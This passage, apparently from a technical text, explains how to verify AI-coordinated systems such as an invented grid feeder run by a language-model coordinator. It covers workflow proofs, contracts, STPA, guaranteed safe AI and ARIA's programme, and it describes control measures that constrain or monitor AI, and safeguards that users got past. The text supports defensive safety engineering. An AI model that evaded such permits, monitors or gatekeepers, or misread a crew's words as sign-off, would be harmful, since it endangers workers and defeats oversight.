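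Every branch and loop has an owner, the participant that decides what happens next and tells the others involved. For example, suppose A tosses a coin repeatedly until it lands tails, and B must do one piece of work after each head. B cannot know when to stop unless A tells it, so the software automatically adds the necessary messages from A to B. Bollig and colleagues proved that any partly completed run of the derived programs can continue to the end. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. If the original workflow puts human approval before an action, the derived programs preserve that order.

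The result assumes that loops end and that AI calls return an answer, and Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work. This matters for a grid because the storm that brings down the lines may also cut the connection to the language model.

### When a proof has to trust the AI

A coordinator that waits for ever satisfies the crew rule. The company also wants a rule that supply comes back:

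G (signed off → F closed).

The repaired protocol fails this rule because nothing prevents the coordinator from choosing to wait every time. Engineers who leave the AI unconstrained can therefore get strong proofs that something never happens, but they cannot prove that the AI will eventually do something useful. To prove that, they must make an assumption about the AI or add conventional software that acts when the AI doesn't.

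The same division applies to the properties that Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025) propose for two common communication protocols in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*. Agents use the Model Context Protocol to reach tools and Agent-to-Agent to delegate work to each other. They list 16 properties for the agent in charge and 14 for the lifecycle of a subtask. Some properties restrict the order of events. For example, a subtask may begin only when every subtask it depends on is complete, and the agent in charge may call only tools and agents that have passed validation. Allegrini and colleagues assume that this validation works correctly. Other properties require progress, such as an eventual response to every request, and these depend on other agents answering.

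Developers still have to show that a particular system has these properties, and checking them together is worthwhile because they can conflict. For example, one property requires every subtask the agent sends out to start eventually, and another requires a cancelled subtask to stay cancelled forever. If a user can cancel a subtask after the agent sends it out but before work starts, no system can satisfy both.

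In *Lean4Agent*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) go further and try to prove that a workflow makes sense. Their system first checks the workflow's structure, then gives each AI step a *precondition*, which must hold before the step, and a *postcondition*, which the step should make true. Lean checks that earlier steps provide everything later ones need. For example, it could reject a feeder workflow that tells the coordinator to close the switch after sign-off if no earlier step obtains the sign-off. The proof assumes that an AI step can achieve its postcondition whenever its precondition holds. A third check inspects the record of an actual run to see whether the steps achieved their postconditions.

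Wang and colleagues tested five language models on two benchmarks, using three workflows that passed the check and three that failed it on each. The models solved 58.3% of difficult programming problems with the passing workflows and 43.5% with the others. On questions about AI research papers, they scored 36.6% and 27.5%. With only three workflows in each group, some of the difference could come from the particular workflows chosen. The results are still useful evidence that a clearer workflow helps, but a 58.3% success rate also shows that the proof guarantees little about the result.

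A language model wrote the preconditions and postconditions in these experiments. The researchers checked all 1,460 by hand and found 36 errors, but correcting them did not change any verdicts. This is encouraging for workflows of this size, though a single wrong condition about a repair crew could be fatal.

### Small models and large systems

Adding the batteries to the repaired feeder model makes it much larger. If the software blocks a fifth battery from exporting, 386 on-off combinations remain. Multiplying these by the five states of the crew protocol gives 1,930 states, which a computer can check almost instantly. But each additional battery doubles the number of combinations before any limit applies, and 50 batteries have 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Engineers call this growth the *state explosion*.

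They can often avoid it by leaving out details. In the invented feeder, the voltage depends only on how many batteries export, so the model can record a number from 0 to 4 instead of listing which ones do. It then needs only 25 states, however many batteries there are. On a real feeder, a battery's effect varies with its position, so this simplification could merge a safe combination with a dangerous one. The engineers would have to justify using it.

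Most of the published demonstrations are small, such as Khan's two agents and the short workflows that Xavier and colleagues wrote. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. They found no approach that was sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the meaning of the original requirements while keeping the agent useful. They gave the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, because each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.

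Dantas and colleagues consider specification the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Faster checkers would not help, because they would still be proving the wrong rule. For the feeder, it seems wise to have an engineer write the crew rule by hand and test it on short scenarios, such as the crew that returns after lunch.

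Many agents also do not follow a fixed graph. An agent may write its own plan or add other agents while it runs, and a check of the original graph does not cover the new one. Engineers can check the new graph before the agent continues, or monitor each run as it happens. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026) propose such monitoring in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, but they do not yet report an empirical study.

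### The right order and the wrong command

The main objection to these methods is that they verify which actions the AI may take and in what order, but not whether it has understood the situation or chosen the right values for its commands. Bollig and colleagues, for example, asked language models to write workflows for evaluating an arithmetic expression, with the convention that the whole result should be 0 if the expression included a division by zero. All ten workflows from GPT-4.1 passed the checks at the first attempt and ran to completion, but only six gave the right answer. The other four had no deadlocks and their messages matched, but they treated only the division as 0 and returned −10.

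A feeder coordinator can make equivalent mistakes, such as following every rule about approvals and then reconnecting the wrong street first. Misunderstanding is more dangerous if the coordinator itself enters the sign-off. If a crew leader says over the radio, "We're nearly done", and the language model records this as a sign-off, the switch may close while the crew is still working, even though the software follows the verified protocol exactly. The proof shows only that the switch stays open unless the AI believes that the crew has signed off. Fisher and Dennis met the same limit with their rational agents.

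However, the engineers can prevent this problem by having the crew enter the sign-off on its own device, which sends it directly to the register. The rule then no longer depends on the AI's understanding. As long as the model matches the real system and the coordinator has no other route to the switch, such as a forgotten maintenance connection, the repaired protocol protects a crew that uses the register correctly, whatever the AI does. This result is valuable for a hazard that can kill people, and testing the language model could not provide it, however extensive the tests.

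The model can also cover some rules about values by including the limit of four exporting batteries, or a count of how often each battery has discharged that day. With three possible counts (0, 1 or 2), ten batteries multiply the number of states by 3¹⁰ = 59,049, which is still manageable. But a model of the protocol cannot show that four is a safe limit, so the physical effects of commands that are each permissible need a separate analysis.

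Strict permission rules also block the AI when it is right. If the crew leader's device breaks and the crew has gone home, the sign-off never arrives and the street stays without power. The company will want an override, perhaps one that requires two operators to telephone every crew member. The override adds another way to operate the switch, so the engineers must include it in the model and run the check again.

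## When safe parts make an unsafe whole

Suppose an inspector tests one of the feeder's ten batteries with the other nine switched off. The voltage rises from 1.02 to 1.04, well below the limit of 1.10, so the inspector certifies it. The other nine pass the same test. All ten certificates are correct, but the voltage reaches the limit when four batteries export at once, and a fifth raises it to 1.12. Testing the batteries in pairs would not reveal the problem, since all 45 pairs reach only 1.06. All 120 groups of three and all 210 groups of four also pass, but all 252 groups of five fail.

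Overvoltage is an *emergent* hazard here because it arises from interactions between components, not from any one alone. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists three conditions under which engineers can safely analyse parts one by one and add up the results. Each part must behave the same alone as in the system, no feedback loops may connect the parts, and engineers must be able to examine the interactions two at a time. These conditions hold for a machine's weight but not for the voltage on a shared line.

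### Accidents in which nothing broke

A car rental company in coastal Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the rental cars disabled themselves during the crossing. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived, even though the devices and the ferries had all worked as designed.

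Leveson and Thomas explain the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in a similar way. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals while the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running then. Its programmers had started it early to spread the load on the processor, and it shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

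In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind on a wet runway. Before allowing braking, its software checked for a load of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear leg and for wheels turning at 72 knots or more. One side touched down first, and the wheels slid on the water. Thomas (2018) recounts that the wheel brakes were unavailable for 4 seconds and reverse thrust for 9, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

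Leveson and Thomas chose such cases to promote their own method, so the cases do not show what share of accidents happens this way. In each case, the design relied on an assumption that can be stated in one sentence, such as "a parked car stands still", and that was false in the conditions the system met.

### Contracts

A *contract* puts such assumptions in writing. It is a pair of statements for a component: what it assumes of its surroundings, p, and what it guarantees if the assumptions hold, q. A component M fulfils the contract (p, q) if

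every behaviour of M that satisfies p also satisfies q.

*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023), which presents a software tool for combining contracts, uses an equivalent definition. A component's surroundings include the other components. When p is false, the contract allows any behaviour. The battery certificates amount to contracts in which p includes "no other battery is exporting". When two batteries export at once, both assumptions are false, so neither certificate guarantees anything.

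Engineers combine contracts with the *assume-guarantee rule*. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) gives a simple version with two premises:

1. M₁ guarantees q whenever p holds.
2. M₂ guarantees p unconditionally.

M₁ and M₂ together therefore guarantee q. On the feeder, M₁ could be the line with its batteries, and M₂ could be software that issues export permits. Then p is "at most four batteries export" and q is "the voltage is at most 1.10". Premise 1 also requires the starting voltage to stay within the operational design domain. Neither component controls that, so it remains an assumption of the combined system.

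Contracts also let suppliers work separately. A company can replace a component with any other that assumes no more and guarantees at least as much, without redoing the safety argument for the whole system.

### Circular assumptions

Two components often depend on each other. If M₁ guarantees q assuming p, and M₂ guarantees p assuming q, the two together do not necessarily guarantee p and q. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows why with two small processes. One repeatedly sets c to the current value of d, and the other repeatedly sets d to the current value of c. Both values start at 0.

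If the guarantees are "c is always 0" and "d is always 0", each process fulfils its guarantee if the other does, and both values do stay at 0. If the guarantees are instead "c eventually becomes 1" and "d eventually becomes 1", each process still fulfils its guarantee if the other does, because it would copy the 1. But neither value ever changes, so both of these guarantees are false.

The difference is that "always 0" can only be broken at a particular moment. Whichever process broke it first would have done so while its own assumption was still true, which its contract rules out. There is no such moment for "eventually becomes 1". *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) therefore uses a stricter form of contract, in which q must hold for the first n + 1 steps if p has held for the first n. With n = 0, both guarantees hold at step 1. That makes both assumptions true for one step,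 so both guarantees hold at step 2, and so on for every later step.

Suppose each battery on the feeder may start exporting only if it measures a voltage of 1.08 or less. If the batteries start one at a time, the fourth takes the voltage to 1.10 and the fifth stays off. But if all ten measure 1.02 at the same moment, they all start and the voltage jumps to 1.22. No battery can guarantee the next voltage if others may change their output in the same step. The style of specification in Abadi and Lamport's 1994 paper likewise generally requires an explicit condition that different components' outputs never change simultaneously.

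Giving each battery its own second in a ten-second cycle would satisfy this condition, provided that each change finishes before the next battery takes its reading. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) also includes time in the assumptions to break circular dependencies between components. Incer and colleagues are more cautious. Their tool does not combine two components that drive each other's inputs if both make assumptions about those inputs. This rule also excludes the harmless "always 0" example, but rejecting a harmless design does less damage than accepting an unsound proof.

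### Sharing the line

The feeder can tolerate a rise of 0.08, or four batteries' worth, and engineers can divide this among the batteries in several ways. The simplest contract limits every battery to 40% of full power. Ten batteries then produce 10 × 0.4 = 4 batteries' worth, and they don't have to communicate. But if only four are charged, they produce 1.6 batteries' worth, even though the feeder could take 4.

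A shared budget avoids this waste. Software issues four permits, and a battery exports only while it holds one. This scheme relies on communication. If a battery loses contact while it holds a permit, the software must not reissue that permit, because the battery may still be exporting. If permits expire after ten minutes, the feeder could lose a quarter of its output for that long.

The remaining option is a limit that depends on the measured voltage. Each battery may export at full power up to 1.06. Above that, its limit falls in a straight line, reaching zero at 1.10. With n batteries, each at a fraction u of full power,

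V = 1.02 + 0.02nu and u = (1.10 − V)/0.04.

For ten batteries this gives u = 1/3 and V ≈ 1.087. The table compares the three invented contracts, with output measured in batteries at full power.

| Contract | Output, ten batteries ready | Output, four ready | Voltage with ten ready, if the starting voltage drifts to 1.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of 40% | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.12 |
| Four permits | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.12 |
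| Voltage-dependent limit | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.09 |

The voltage-dependent limit gives up some output but tolerates a wrong assumption about the starting voltage. It is also slow, because the batteries have to change their output gradually. If all ten went straight to full power at a reading of 1.02, they would again push the voltage to 1.22. The contract could prevent this by letting each battery change its output by at most 1% of full power per reading, so that all ten together move the voltage by no more than 0.002 between readings. A battery would then need 100 readings to reach full power. Permits seem better where the starting voltage is well known, and the voltage-dependent limit where it isn't.

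### Searching the control loops for hazards

Engineers can't write a contract for an interaction until someone has noticed it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding dangerous interactions. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the *control structure*, which shows which people or components command which others, and what information comes back. On the feeder, operators instruct the coordinator, and the coordinator commands the battery controllers, which regulate the batteries. Measurements and status reports travel the other way.

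The analysts next take each command and look for *unsafe control actions*, contexts in which the command, or its absence, leads to a hazard in the worst case. There are four types. These are examples for the coordinator's command "start exporting":

| Type | Example on the feeder |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command | During an outage, the coordinator starts no battery while a clinic depends on them |
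| Giving the command | It starts a fifth battery while four are exporting |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | When it rotates the work, it starts battery 5 before battery 1 has stopped |
| Lasting too long or ending too soon | It lets four batteries keep exporting after midday sun has raised the starting voltage to 1.04 |

Analysts reverse each unsafe command on the list to get a constraint, such as "the coordinator must not start battery 5 until battery 1 has stopped". They list an unsafe command even if a safeguard, such as the permit software, should block it.

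Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete. The types do cover every way a command can be wrong, but analysts still have to think of the contexts in which a command would be unsafe, and they can't prove that they haven't missed one, such as the clinic.

The last step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe command could come about or how a safe one could fail to take effect. Suppose battery 1 acknowledges a stop command at once but takes 30 seconds to wind down. The coordinator records only three batteries as exporting and starts battery 5 while battery 1 is still winding down, so the voltage briefly reaches 1.12. The coordinator treated an acknowledgement that the command had been received as confirmation that output was zero, much as the lander's software mistook a vibration for touchdown. The remedy is for batteries to report their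 measured output. In another scenario, the coordinator sends the two commands in the right order, but the network delivers them in reverse.

This step depends heavily on the analysts' skill. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, presents a more formal procedure, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. STPA's own developers claim in the handbook that it found every scenario older methods found, and many more.

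When a language model is the controller, the analysts can still list unsafe commands, because that doesn't require knowing how the model works. Explaining why the model would issue one is harder, since "the model misread its input" could be the cause of any of them. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a type of hazard-analysis tool that uses a language model. Its control structure includes the model, the software that validates the model's output and the engineer on call. The hazards it identifies include a model call that nobody logs and a report emailed while validation errors remain. These failures occur in the connections around the model, so engineers can prevent them without understanding the model.

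### Failures between AI agents

In late 2025, two of the four agents in a research system asked each other for clarification for eleven days, which cost $47,000. Ye and Tan (2026) retell the incident in *Agent Contracts* without giving the messages, but the pattern resembles the "eventually becomes 1" example in that each agent may have been ready to finish as soon as the other was satisfied.

Ye and Tan tested whether limits prevent such loops. In one experiment, a coding agent wrote programs for 70 problems and a reviewing agent tested them, then approved them or asked for changes. The agents attempted each problem twice, once with a limit of 50,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), at most three rounds, and messages telling them how much remained, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. The limits reduced average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461.

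The reported variance for the unlimited runs implies a standard deviation of about 73,000 tokens, more than twice the average, so a few very long runs probably used much of the total. The pairs solved 42 problems without limits and 37 with them. Ye and Tan point out that this difference is not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The limited runs also differed in three ways at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered.

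In another experiment, three agents researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics. Ye and Tan report no violations of their "conservation law", under which the agents' budgets may not add up to more than the total. But this measures only the tokens allocated to the agents. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before a monitor stopped it, because the monitor can count a model call's tokens only after the call ends. In a research system, such an overrun wastes money. On the feeder, the equivalent would be discovering the fifth battery only at 1.12, so a battery must have its permit before it exports.

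The experiments also do not separate one agent's mistakes from failures that arise between agents. Researchers could separate them by testing each agent alone with correct inputs and comparing the results with the group's. Khan's sessions, in which agents acted on out-of-date information, come closer to measuring an interaction failure.

### Joining suppliers' assurance cases

A grid company that buys batteries from one firm and a coordinator from another cannot write the whole assurance case itself. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) proposes modular cases, in which each supplier writes the case for its own component. The supplier also publishes an interface with *guarantees*, which others may rely on, and *demands*, which others must meet. The manufacturer of the whole system connects each demand to a guarantee in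 another supplier's case.

Their example is a component that detects whether a worker is in an area. Its supplier claims that the answer is always correct, provided the input data are free of certain faults. The sensor's supplier can guarantee the absence of those faults. But if the sensor is an infrared camera, the safety case also assumes that workers' body heat is visible through their clothes. No other component can guarantee this, so it becomes a restriction on use, such as a rule about what workers may wear.

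On the feeder, the battery supplier might guarantee that a battery adds at most 0.02 and obeys its permit, but demand that the voltage stay at or below 1.10. The feeder's case guarantees that limit only if the batteries obey. Because the two cases depend on each other, connecting demands to guarantees is not enough to make the argument sound. Each guarantee must also last one step longer than the assumption it depends on. For example, the battery must still obey for a moment after the voltage passes 1.10, and not reset its electronics at that instant.

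Checking interfaces against each other also covers only what suppliers thought to include. If the battery's interface omits the 30 seconds it takes to wind down, every demand may still have a matching guarantee. The system's builder therefore needs a hazard analysis of the whole system as well as the suppliers' safety cases. Adler and Klaes discussed their proposal in a workshop with industry, insurers and standards experts. The workshop provided useful feedback on feasibility, but it doesn't show that the method finds such omissions.

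### A contract for a language model

A contract for the coordinator's language model might assume clear instructions and accurate reports, and guarantee a sensible restoration plan. Nobody can check the assumption or the guarantee, because the inputs can be any text and "sensible" has no definition. Engineers have tried several workarounds.

Ye and Tan propose contracts with seven parts: inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resources, time, success criteria and conditions for stopping. Software can enforce the limits on tools, time and most resources, but it can only score success, for instance by checking whether a code reviewer found 80% of the problems. A contract can therefore stop a bad run but cannot guarantee that a run will succeed.

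Du and Chan offer a contract based on probability. They treat the model's output as an ideal setting plus an error δ, and assume that

P(|δ| > ε) ≤ β(ε),

where β(ε) is an upper bound on the chance of an error larger than ε. If the underlying controller responds smoothly to its settings, a small error causes only a small disturbance, which control engineers know how to handle. This could work if the model chose only the voltage at which batteries start to reduce their output, since 1.07 instead of 1.06 is a small error. A switch is either open or closed, so a wrong command has no small version. Somebody also has to establish β, and the value that holds on calm days may not hold in a storm. Du and Chan themselves call the approach a design template and not a theorem.

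It is better for the safety argument to assume nothing about the model. Conventional software enforces the list of permitted commands and issues at most four permits, regardless of the model's output. As long as the batteries obey their permits, this satisfies the second premise of the assume-guarantee rule, that at most four batteries export, and the model's contract can be empty.

An empty contract also doesn't guarantee that the coordinator will do useful work. The company could add a statistical guarantee, such as "in 95 of 100 storms like those in the tests, the plan restores supply within an hour", and use it to decide whether the coordinator is worth buying. Any component that relied on this guarantee for safety would also have to be safe in the other five storms.

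## Proofs about the physical world

The permit software limits how many of the feeder's batteries export at once, but the resulting voltage also depends on the line. To prove anything about the voltage, engineers need a mathematical model of the line, and the conclusion is only as reliable as that model.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use the term *guaranteed safe AI* for AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components produce the guarantee:

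- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings respond to its actions.
- A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* provides evidence that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The evidence might be a proof, or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. (This is a broader sense than the programs that check neural networks.)

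The definition also requires the specification to express how much risk society accepts, and the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The model should err on the side of caution where feasible.

Without a world model, a specification can restrict only the AI's outputs, as in "never command a fifth battery to export". Proving a statement about an outcome, such as "the voltage never exceeds 1.10", requires a model of how commands change the voltage.

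Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety a version would provide if it worked. The ranks are not comparable between components.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
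| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few tractable properties | Randomised tests from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics | Logic, with learned components for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
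| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Rules that AI composes from parts audited by humans | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A method that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
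| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A short calculation of the feeder's voltage can reach level 10, but its specification is only at level 3 because it covers a single property.

Engineers can combine models of different strengths for one system, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a loose model of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of actions a person might take and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. This handles *Knightian uncertainty*, where engineers know the possibilities but have no good basis for assigning probabilities. *Bayesian uncertainty* is uncertainty they can express as probabilities.

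### Calculating every state the feeder could enter

*Reachability analysis* computes every state that a system could enter from a given set of starting states. Let S₀ be the starting states, U the permitted commands and W the possible values of everything uncertain. If f(x, u, w) is the state that follows x, the states reachable one step after Sₖ are

Sₖ₊₁ = {f(x, u, w) : x in Sₖ, u in U, w in W}.

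The system is safe for N steps if none of the sets S₀ to S_N contains an unsafe state. As in model checking, U can contain every permitted command, in which case the result holds whichever of them a language model chooses.

A voltage can take infinitely many values, so instead of single states, reachability software works with sets of states, represented as ranges or other shapes. As with the bounds for neural networks, the computed set is usually slightly larger than the true one, so it may contain an unsafe state that the system can never reach.

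For the feeder, one step needs only a common approximation for the voltage change along a line:

ΔV ≈ (RP + XQ)/V.

R is the line's resistance and X is its reactance, the line's additional opposition to alternating current. P is active power, which does useful work, and Q is reactive power, which flows back and forth between the equipment and the grid. Both are positive when a battery exports them. Like the voltage, all these quantities are expressed as multiples of standard values. *Arbitrage Tactics in the Local Markets via Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a linear model of a distribution grid to check that electricity trades respect the grid's limits.

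Suppose, using invented values, that R = 0.2, X = 0.1, and each battery exports P = 0.1 with no reactive power. If we take V in the denominator as 1, each battery raises the voltage by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. With a starting voltage of exactly 1.02, every voltage the permit rule allows therefore stays within the limit, as before.

Nobody knows a line's resistance exactly, and it changes with temperature. Suppose R could be anything from 0.18 to 0.22 and the starting voltage anything from 1.01 to 1.02. With four batteries, the voltage then lies between

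1.01 + 0.18 × 0.4 = 1.082 and 1.02 + 0.22 × 0.4 = 1.108.

The upper end of the voltage range exceeds the limit, so the proof fails. With three batteries the highest voltage is 1.086, which is within the limit, so allowing for the uncertainty reduces the output by a quarter.

The engineers can recover the fourth battery by having each one absorb reactive power, with Q = −0.03. If X is between 0.09 and 0.11, the worst case combines the highest R with the lowest X:

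1.02 + 0.22 × 0.4 − 0.09 × 0.12 = 1.0972.

The proof now succeeds, but perhaps not for long. If the starting voltage can rise by up to 0.002 a minute as the sun comes out, the bound passes 1.10 during the second minute. With three batteries and no reactive power, it stays within the limit for seven minutes. A guarantee for a whole afternoon therefore needs new measurements, or a much more cautious plan. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest approving an AI system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. (The voltage formula is also an approximation, so a complete proof would need a bound on its error.)

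### A neighbour's solar panels

Suppose a household installs solar panels that export as much power as one battery, and doesn't tell the grid company. The noon voltage with all batteries off is then 1.04. Four batteries that absorb reactive power add 0.068 at the nominal values of R and X, so the voltage reaches 1.108.

An expert who rechecks the proof will find no mistake, because it is still true that four batteries cannot take the voltage above 1.0972 if the starting voltage is at most 1.02 and R and X stay within their ranges. But the feeder's starting voltage is now above 1.02, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

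For a safety proof, a world model is *valid* if it includes everything the real system can do that matters to the specification. It may also include things that never happen, which cannot make the proof unsound but can make it too restrictive to be useful. Suppose the engineers allow for unregistered panels with up to twice the output of a battery. In the worst case, these add 0.22 × 0.2 = 0.044 to the voltage. The company could then prove the feeder safe only by leaving nine of its ten batteries idle, because a second active battery could take the voltage to 1.103. It could use the batteries more by requiring households to register their panels, or by checking the starting voltage during operation.

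### Why seek a guarantee at all?

The argument in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has roughly five premises:

1. Safety-critical AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants.
2. Meeting such standards requires evidence that justifies high confidence and says how likely serious harm is.
3. Tests alone cannot provide this evidence.
4. A guarantee about physical outcomes needs a world model, a specification and a verifier.
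5. Engineers can build all three at an acceptable cost.

It follows that developers of these systems should work towards such guarantees and, above some level of risk, should have to provide them.

Few people would dispute the first two premises for a system that can electrocute a repair crew. Dalrymple and colleagues support the third by noting that experts evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Conditions can also change after the tests. For instance, human drivers might become more aggressive around driverless cars once they get used to sharing the road with them.

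The fourth premise has an acknowledged exception. If researchers could extract an understandable set of rules from an AI, they might prove those rules safe without a separate world model. However, the environment is often simpler than the AI that acts in it, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing well. This is plausible for the feeder, since engineers understand electrical lines much better than they understand language models.

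The fifth premise is the weakest. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to automate much of the work of finding proofs, and costs to fall as developers reuse specifications and methods. They also cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for mathematical models, but bridge engineers mostly used them to estimate loads and add safety margins, so it is weak evidence that formal proof is practical.

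### How far the objections reach

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) also disputes the fifth premise. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that no physically deployed system has a guarantee of the kind proposed. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that internal bugs would not make its software fail. Their proofs did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

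Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a proof covers only the model. They reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that these are written down in a world model. An engineer who merely tested the feeder before the neighbour bought solar panels would have relied on the same assumption about the starting voltage, perhaps without noticing, although an assumption can still be false when it is written down.

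Dickson also thinks the most serious AI threats are too complex to model. To predict precisely what a new virus would do to people, researchers would have to simulate whole human bodies for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares the biology that some proposals require to a thousand years of progress. However, he broadly supports using AI to develop verified software.

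A commenter on Dickson's post calls this a straw man, because one of the proposals is only for a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. That would not require simulating a human body. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI that verifies whether the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence stays below a bound, and Dickson's objection to this second proposal is fair.

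In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who works on provably safe systems, replies that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, so they don't need to verify every possible system. Another commenter likes that approach for software but still finds the proposals Dickson criticises "wildly unrealistic". Engineers routinely design electrical equipment to be easy to analyse.

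Measuring the starting conditions is a similar problem. Dickson sees no prospect of measuring a person in enough detail, because the map of about a millionth of a human brain that Google scientists finished in 2024 took 1.4 petabytes of data. The state of the feeder is much easier to measure, since it consists of a few voltages, ten battery charges and the position of a switch. Even so, if the starting voltage reading can be 0.005 too low, the four-battery bound rises from 1.0972 to 1.1022, and the engineers need a better meter or a more cautious plan.

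Where no model is certain, the guarantee can be a probability. If a proof covers n steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the system satisfies the specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With one step per minute and ε = 10⁻⁶, this gives 99.86% for a day but only 59% for a year. Guaranteeing 99% for a year would require ε below about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The real system may do better, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. But somebody has to justify ε, and past voltage readings are weak evidence of whether a neighbour will install equipment that the model leaves out. Aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour would be even harder to support this way.

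Some limits may be more fundamental. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified versions of the problem of an AI verifying the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete. No known method solves every case of such a problem efficiently, though engineers often solve particular cases. The result is a warning about general-purpose AI, but it doesn't rule out a proof about one feeder.

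Even a correct proof from a valid model applies only to a machine that matches the one described in the proof. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that the circuits in a delivered device match those in the proof, and concludes that guarantees would need intensive, continuing inspection. The feeder's owner would have to check that the installed cable has the resistance assumed in the model, and check again after every repair.

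### ARIA's change of course

Dickson expects AI to help find proofs, but not to help much with modelling until it is far more capable than people. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, is funding work to use AI for both. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

The original plan, Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, was to show that the most capable AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical and business-critical work under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does. The target applications included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, researchers on one project,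 SAILS, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a planned competition to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. He thought the competition would probably have ended without selecting a team. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof.

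ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical infrastructure and made cybersecurity the priority, while letting existing projects finish. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general chat service, but had since concluded that high-risk AI would not stay out of open use. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Neither reason involves a failed attempt to prove a grid safe, so the change is not evidence that such proofs are impossible. However, the cancelled work might have shown whether they are practical.

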